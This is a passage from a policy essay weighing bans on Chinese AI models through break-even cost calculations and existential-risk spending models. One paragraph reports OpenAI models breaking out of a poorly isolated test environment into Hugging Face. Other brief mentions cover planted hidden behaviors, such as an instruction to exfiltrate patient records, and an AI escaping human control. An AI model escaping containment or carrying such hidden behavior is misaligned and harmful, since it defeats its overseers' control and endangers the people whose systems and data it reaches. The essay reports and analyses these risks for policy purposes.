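| A government obtains data sent to a hosted model | Who runs the service, and which laws apply to them | Keeps data from the excluded state, but not from the trusted one |
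| A government stops the service | The same | Removes one state's power to do so and leaves the other's, as the June order showed |
| Answers favor a government's views | The model, though its home country's laws influence its training | Lowers the average risk |
| An attacker hijacks the model, or it writes flawed code | The model and how the buyer uses it | Helps only if all the excluded models are worse |
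| A criminal uses the model for attacks | Its abilities, and whether its weights are public | Almost nothing, since criminals can download it anyway |
| The developer planted a hidden behavior | The developer's motives and its government's power over it | Probably lowers the risk by an unknown amount |

An origin rule is well suited to addressing the first two risks when the model is a hosted service. Even then, the rule only needs to cover who runs the service, because a company that runs a Chinese model's weights on its own machines already avoids both risks.

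Planted behavior is the best argument for excluding the weights too, because no available test can rule it out. Political leaning is a weaker argument, because a buyer can measure it in the languages its customers use, and it may hardly matter in a program that sorts invoices. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. A restriction is easier to justify for a power grid than for a restaurant's booking system, because a rare hidden behavior could do far more damage in the grid.

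The risk from a model also depends on what the buyer allows it to do. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observed that the most important news that week was what a model had done, although Washington and Beijing had spent the week arguing about whose models to use. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the break-in to poor containment, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and relied on a test environment that was supposed to be isolated but wasn't. Buyers can improve containment whatever model they choose. If a hospital ran a Chinese open-weight model on a server with no outside connection, patients' records couldn't leave over the network even if the model contained a hidden instruction to send them out, though a doctor would still need to check the doses it recommended.

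## Setting cost against assurance: a worked calculation

Nobody knows how many AI models contain hidden behavior or how likely a hostile government is to exploit it, so officials can't add up the benefits of an origin rule, but they can ask how large those benefits would have to be to justify the cost. Sunstein (2024) defends this approach, called *break-even analysis*, for cases where ordinary cost-benefit analysis isn't enough. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), the White House budget office tells agencies to use it when they can't put a price on important benefits. The White House (2025) reinstated the 2003 version of that office's guidance early in President Trump's second term.

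### The break-even formula

For a ban on Chinese models in American businesses, the calculation has five steps:

1. Name the rule. Here it is a ban on both hosted services and downloaded weights.
2. Name the alternative. Here, companies may use any model that passes a set of tests.
3. Count the extra cost per year. The highest figure in circulation is $12 billion, which is probably too high.
4. State the harm to be avoided and what it would cost. An example is a hidden flaw that lets an attacker shut down much of the power grid.
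5. Ask how much the rule lowers the yearly probability of that harm, beyond what the tests would achieve anyway.

The rule breaks even when:

required fall in yearly probability = extra yearly cost ÷ loss avoided

| Loss avoided (illustrations, not estimates) | If the ban costs $12 billion a year | If it costs $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 12 percentage points | 3 points |
| $1 trillion | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
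| $10 trillion | 0.12 points | 0.03 points |

To lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 12 percentage points, the ban would have to prevent one about every eight years. If the yearly chance is only 5% to begin with, no rule can lower it by 12 points, so even a perfectly effective ban would fail the test. For a $1 trillion disaster, the required fall is 1.2 points, or one disaster prevented about every 83 years, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the ban would achieve that. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling policies out than for showing that they are justified.

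Whether a ban justifies its cost can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the ban would remove 80% of that risk. Compared with doing nothing, the ban lowers the annual probability by 1.6 percentage points, which is enough to justify its cost. But if tests would remove 60% of the risk, or 1.2 points, the ban lowers the probability by only 0.4 points more than the tests, which is not enough.

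Recent American origin rules have been much cheaper. GAO's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) reports BIS's estimate that a rule on connected-car technology from foreign adversaries would cost $160 million to $250 million a year. GAO's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) reports the Justice Department's estimate of about $459 million a year for a rule that keeps Americans' sensitive data from countries of concern. Either rule would cover its cost if it lowered the yearly probability of a $100 billion loss by half a percentage point. BIS and the Justice Department described the security benefits but did not quantify them. A $12 billion ban would cost 26 times as much as the data rule, so a description alone would be a much weaker justification for it.

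### Four policies

| Policy | Who pays | What someone verifies | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Whoever suffers the harm | Whatever each buyer chooses to test | Most suppliers, from any country |
| Origin rule | Buyers, through the price premium, and producers that lose sales | The supplier's country and owners | The safety of admitted products, and partners' willingness to keep supplying them |
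| Mandatory checks on every supplier | Suppliers and taxpayers, then buyers through higher prices | Where chips are, who uses them, and how models behave in tests | Hidden behavior that the tests miss, and what a government may order its suppliers to do |
| Origin rule for sensitive uses, checks elsewhere | Power companies, hospitals and similar buyers pay the premium, and everyone else shares the cost of checks | Country for sensitive uses, test results for the rest | Admitted suppliers in sensitive uses, and whatever the tests miss elsewhere |

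The EU is considering an origin rule that would cover cloud computing. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that the European Commission could restrict components from any supplier that is based in a designated high-risk country, has its executive management there, or is controlled by owners there.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is closer to mandatory checks. It would extend security duties to data centers above a certain power capacity, among other businesses. RPC's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025), a review by the independent committee that examines British regulatory proposals, puts the cost to business at £137.7 million a year. The government couldn't estimate how many attacks the bill would prevent, so it used a break-even test too, and found that preventing one attack per business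 would more than cover those businesses' compliance costs.

In 2020 the British government compared two policies for equipment from high-risk suppliers in 5G and fiber networks. A full origin rule would exclude these suppliers everywhere. The mixed policy would exclude them from the core of the network, which handles functions such as user authentication and call routing, and limit their share of the rest. DCMS's *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020* (2020), the responsible department's assessment, put the cost over ten years at £1.58 billion for the mixed policy and £2.10 billion for full exclusion. The mixed policy would break even if it delivered 12% of the benefits the department could price, while full exclusion would have to deliver 16%. The department recommended the mixed policy because technical measures could manage most of the risks, but not national dependence on one supplier.

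Excluding the suppliers from the core accounted for £72 million of the £1.58 billion, or less than 5%. Nearly all the rest was the cost of limiting them elsewhere. If AI purchases are similar, a government could protect its most sensitive systems for a small fraction of the cost of a general ban.

But the mixed policy ended in July 2020, when the UK government announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment and said it would remove all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by 2027. The reason given at the time, Computer Weekly's *UK government enshrines law to strip out high risk suppliers tech* reports, was that American sanctions had made Huawei's supply chain so uncertain that Britain's cybersecurity agency was no longer confident it could guarantee the security of future equipment.

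### What changes the ranking

An invented example shows which inputs matter most. As before, a $1 trillion disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year if nobody restricts or checks anything, so the expected loss is $20 billion a year. Sensitive uses account for three-quarters of this risk but only a tenth of spending on the products in question. The other assumptions are:

- American businesses spend $3 billion a year on Chinese models, and replacements cost five times as much, so an origin rule costs them an extra $12 billion.
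- The origin rule removes 80% of the risk. The other 20% leaks back in, for instance when a company in a third country adapts a banned model and sells it under a new name.
- Checks remove 60% of the risk and cost $2 billion a year, or $1.8 billion if they skip sensitive uses.
- Relying on partner states adds a 2% yearly chance of a cutoff that costs $50 billion, half of it in sensitive uses.

The $2 billion for checks is a little above the cost of the British bill scaled up to the American economy, which is about eight times as large as Britain's. The comparison is rough because the British bill doesn't require tests of AI models.

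For each policy, the table adds up the price premium, the cost of checks, the remaining expected loss and the expected cost of cutoffs. The policy with the lowest total is best.

| Billions of dollars a year | No restriction | Origin rule | Checks on everyone | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 20 | 17 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Replacements cost 1.5 times as much, not 5 | 20 | 6.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
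| Checks remove 90% of the risk, not 60% | 20 | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| Checks remove only 20% | 20 | 17 | 18 | 10.5 |
| 60% of the risk leaks back in, not 20% | 20 | 25 | 10 | 14.5 |
| A 10% yearly chance of a cutoff, not 2% | 20 | 21 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The disaster costs $100 billion, not $1 trillion | 2 | 13.4 | 2.8 | 4 |

Each of the four policies ranks first in at least one row. The origin rule ranks first if good replacements cost less than about 1.85 times as much as the excluded models, which is possible for work that can move to an American open-weight model. At the more plausible total cost of $1.6 billion to $4.7 billion a year, the origin rule comes to $6.6 billion to $9.7 billion and the mixed policy to about $7.5 billion to $7.8 billion, so either could rank first.

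Checks on everyone are the better option if they remove more than 70% of the risk. The Microsoft scanner exceeded that rate, but only on the kind of planted behavior it was built to find. Leakage reduces the value of the origin rule more than any other factor in the table. If more than 35% of the risk leaks back in, the rule is worse than having no rule, and it still costs buyers $12 billion a year.

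The mixed policy no longer outperforms checks if the yearly chance of a cutoff by a partner state rises above 8%. After the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, nobody can rule out a chance that high.

Analysts often test a calculation by raising every input by the same percentage. RPC criticized the British assessment for this, because the source of its 20% adjustments was unclear. In the example, raising the share of risk that checks remove by a fifth, from 60% to 72%, changes which option comes out ahead, while cutting the cost of the ban by a fifth does not. But the cost of the ban is uncertain by far more than a fifth, so a useful range for each input has to come from evidence about that input.

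The example favors the origin rule by counting only risks from excluded suppliers. Checks on all suppliers would also find flaws in products from partner states.

### Counting one loss twice

Estimates of a restriction's cost often come from different sources, and adding them can count the same money twice. Suppose an American manufacturer sells a server for $100,000 that costs $70,000 to make. A new rule stops the sale, and the buyer pays another supplier $120,000 for an equivalent server that costs $90,000 to make. A study of producers would report $100,000 in lost sales, and a study of buyers would report $20,000 in higher costs. Added together, these figures seem to show a loss of $120,000.

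But the buyer still spent the $100,000, on the other server. The manufacturer also saved the $70,000 it would have spent making its own.

| Who | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| American manufacturer | Loses $30,000 in profit |
| Buyer | Pays $20,000 more |
| Other supplier | Gains $30,000 in profit |
| All three together | Lose $20,000 |

The true loss is $20,000, the extra cost of making the second server. That is a sixth of the careless total. If the other supplier is outside the trusted group, its profit doesn't help the members, so the group loses $50,000. Adding ITIF's $77 billion of lost chip revenue to a trade model's estimate of lost GDP would repeat the mistake.

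The same problem affects estimates of the EU's proposal. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) estimates that replacing equipment from high-risk suppliers would cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, while investment in trusted suppliers could grow by up to €2 billion a year. Subtracting the €2 billion as a saving would be wrong because it is largely the operators' own money, most of which the suppliers will have to spend on making the equipment.

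Opponents' figures can err in the other direction. The Next Web's *Chinese chamber of commerce puts a $432bn price tag* describes a study, commissioned by a lobby for Chinese companies in the EU, in which the accounting firm KPMG estimates that replacing Chinese suppliers in 18 sectors would cost €367.8 billion over five years. Of this, €146.2 billion is direct losses from buying new hardware and from dismantling and writing down old equipment, according to Gao (2026) in *EU Plan to Replace Chinese Technology May Cost USD433 Billion, Report Says*.

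Adding write-downs to replacement costs can overstate the loss. If a €100,000 router that should last ten years must be replaced after five, the owner writes off €50,000 and pays €100,000 for a new one that will also last ten years. Ignoring interest and price differences, the owner loses only the five years of service left in the old router, worth €50,000. The sum of €150,000 overstates this because it includes the full price of a new router, which the owner would have had to buy in five years anyway.

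KPMG's figure averages about €74 billion a year, at least 17 times the Commission's figure for mobile networks. Most of the gap is probably because KPMG's figure covers more sectors. To justify its cost, the rule would have to lower the yearly probability of a €1 trillion harm by 7.4 percentage points on KPMG's figure and by about 0.4 points on the Commission's. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the European Parliament's researchers found no separate section on proportionality, where one would expect such a comparison, in the Commission's assessment.

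### Harms too large to price

Some supporters of AI restrictions worry about disasters far larger than $1 trillion, including human extinction. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) offers a way to quantify them in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

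How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

For a rough estimate, Jones assumes that raising spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and by 180 gives 1.8%, so a country should spend nearly 2% of its GDP on reducing the risk. The full model gives 15.8% a year for ten years under its main assumptions, and an average of 8.1% across 10 million simulations with different inputs. None of these figures includes any value for future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that even people who think the risk is very low should be willing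 to give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid it.

The ban's $12 billion cost is about 0.04% of American GDP, or $35 per person. At $10 million per life, the ban would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of everyone in the United States dying by about one in 280,000, a reduction so small that supporters of almost any policy could claim it.

Jones's model also shows that a large danger isn't enough to justify spending. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend is zero, usually because the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Jones's quick test multiplies the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of eliminating that risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile only if the result is above 1. The main assumptions give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth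 as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing, even though the danger would be the same.

A ban on Chinese models in American offices looks like a poor way to prevent extinction. Jones describes two dangers, a malicious person who uses AI to design a virus and a superintelligent AI that escapes human control. Neither depends much on which model an American company uses for office work, and a criminal abroad could still download a banned model. Limits on chip exports look more useful because they affect who can train the strongest models. A ban on the models could also increase the danger if it persuaded Chinese developers to stop publishing their weights, because outside testers would lose their best means of finding problems. Even a small loss of testing could be enough to add back a risk of one in 280,000.

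Many people object that all such probabilities are guesses. A column in DT Next calls the estimates Jones collected "guesstimates", and Jones himself told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. Jones (2025), a presentation of related work on whether to develop risky AI at all, shows how much the answer depends on assumptions about people's attitudes. With a common assumption about how people value extra income, society should accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for very fast growth. If people are more averse to risk, the acceptable chance falls to 2% or less.

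The American government used to treat this uncertainty as a reason not to calculate at all. The Center for Progressive Reform's *National Security Spending Doesn't Have to Clear Cost-Benefit Test* reports that the White House budget office left nearly all homeland security rules out of its yearly totals, because the likelihood and severity of a future attack could only be guessed. But deciding without a calculation still implies a guess about the probability, and break-even analysis makes that guess public. It works reasonably well for a $100 billion blackout, where people can compare the required fall in risk with the record of past attacks. Extinction has no such record, and the required fall is too small to measure, so it makes more sense to ask which policy would reduce the risk most for the same money.

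### When economic and security aims agree

Some officials think economics shouldn't decide the matter. A Commission spokesperson said this when asked about the €368 billion estimate, as Tar (2026) reports in *Security concerns, not economics, drive cybersecurity rules revision, EU Commission says*. This answer suggests that a country has to choose between security and prosperity. The economist Quah (2025), in *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry*, argues that only some policies force that choice.

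Quah divides security policies into two kinds. *Industry-disrupting* policies make a country safer but its economy weaker, such as tariffs that pay for weapons. *Industry-enabling* policies help both, such as subsidies for technology with civilian and military uses. A government with a limited budget chooses the mix that maximizes:

(1 − λ) × economic performance + λ × national security

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how worried the country is about security. At low levels of worry, the government spends its whole budget on enabling policies, and a little more worry changes nothing. Above a threshold, it suddenly starts to disrupt industry. This jump is possible because Quah assumes that each additional disruption does less economic damage than the one before. If each did more damage than the last, policy would be more likely to change gradually.

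The enabling policies probably include shared evaluations of models, a second source of germanium, and the public funding for American open-weight models that Senator Cotton has proposed. A general ban on Chinese models is disruptive, but it could cost less if the funding came first. If the funding produced a good American model at 1.5 times the Chinese price, a later ban would cost $1.5 billion a year in the worked example instead of $12 billion. If the ban came first, companies would pay the higher price until such a model was available.

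Quah assumes that every security policy brings at least some security. Past export controls show that this can be wrong, since foreign competitors have often taken over the sales. Quah's model does not account for such restrictions, which cause disruption without adding security.

The model also helps explain why rival powers restrict more than is good for them. If each responds to the other's worry by becoming equally worried, both can end up above the threshold. Both are then poorer and no safer, but neither will relax its restrictions alone. Quah calls this a prisoner's dilemma and thinks other countries can help, because near the threshold even a small reduction in worry could remove a whole set of restrictions. The paper is a preliminary draft and its section on evidence is unfinished, so the threshold is a prediction that nobody has yet found in data. Still, the idea suggests that a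 country like Singapore could help by requiring location checks on all the AI chips in its data centers and publishing the results. This would give Washington less reason to worry about diversion and cost very little per chip.
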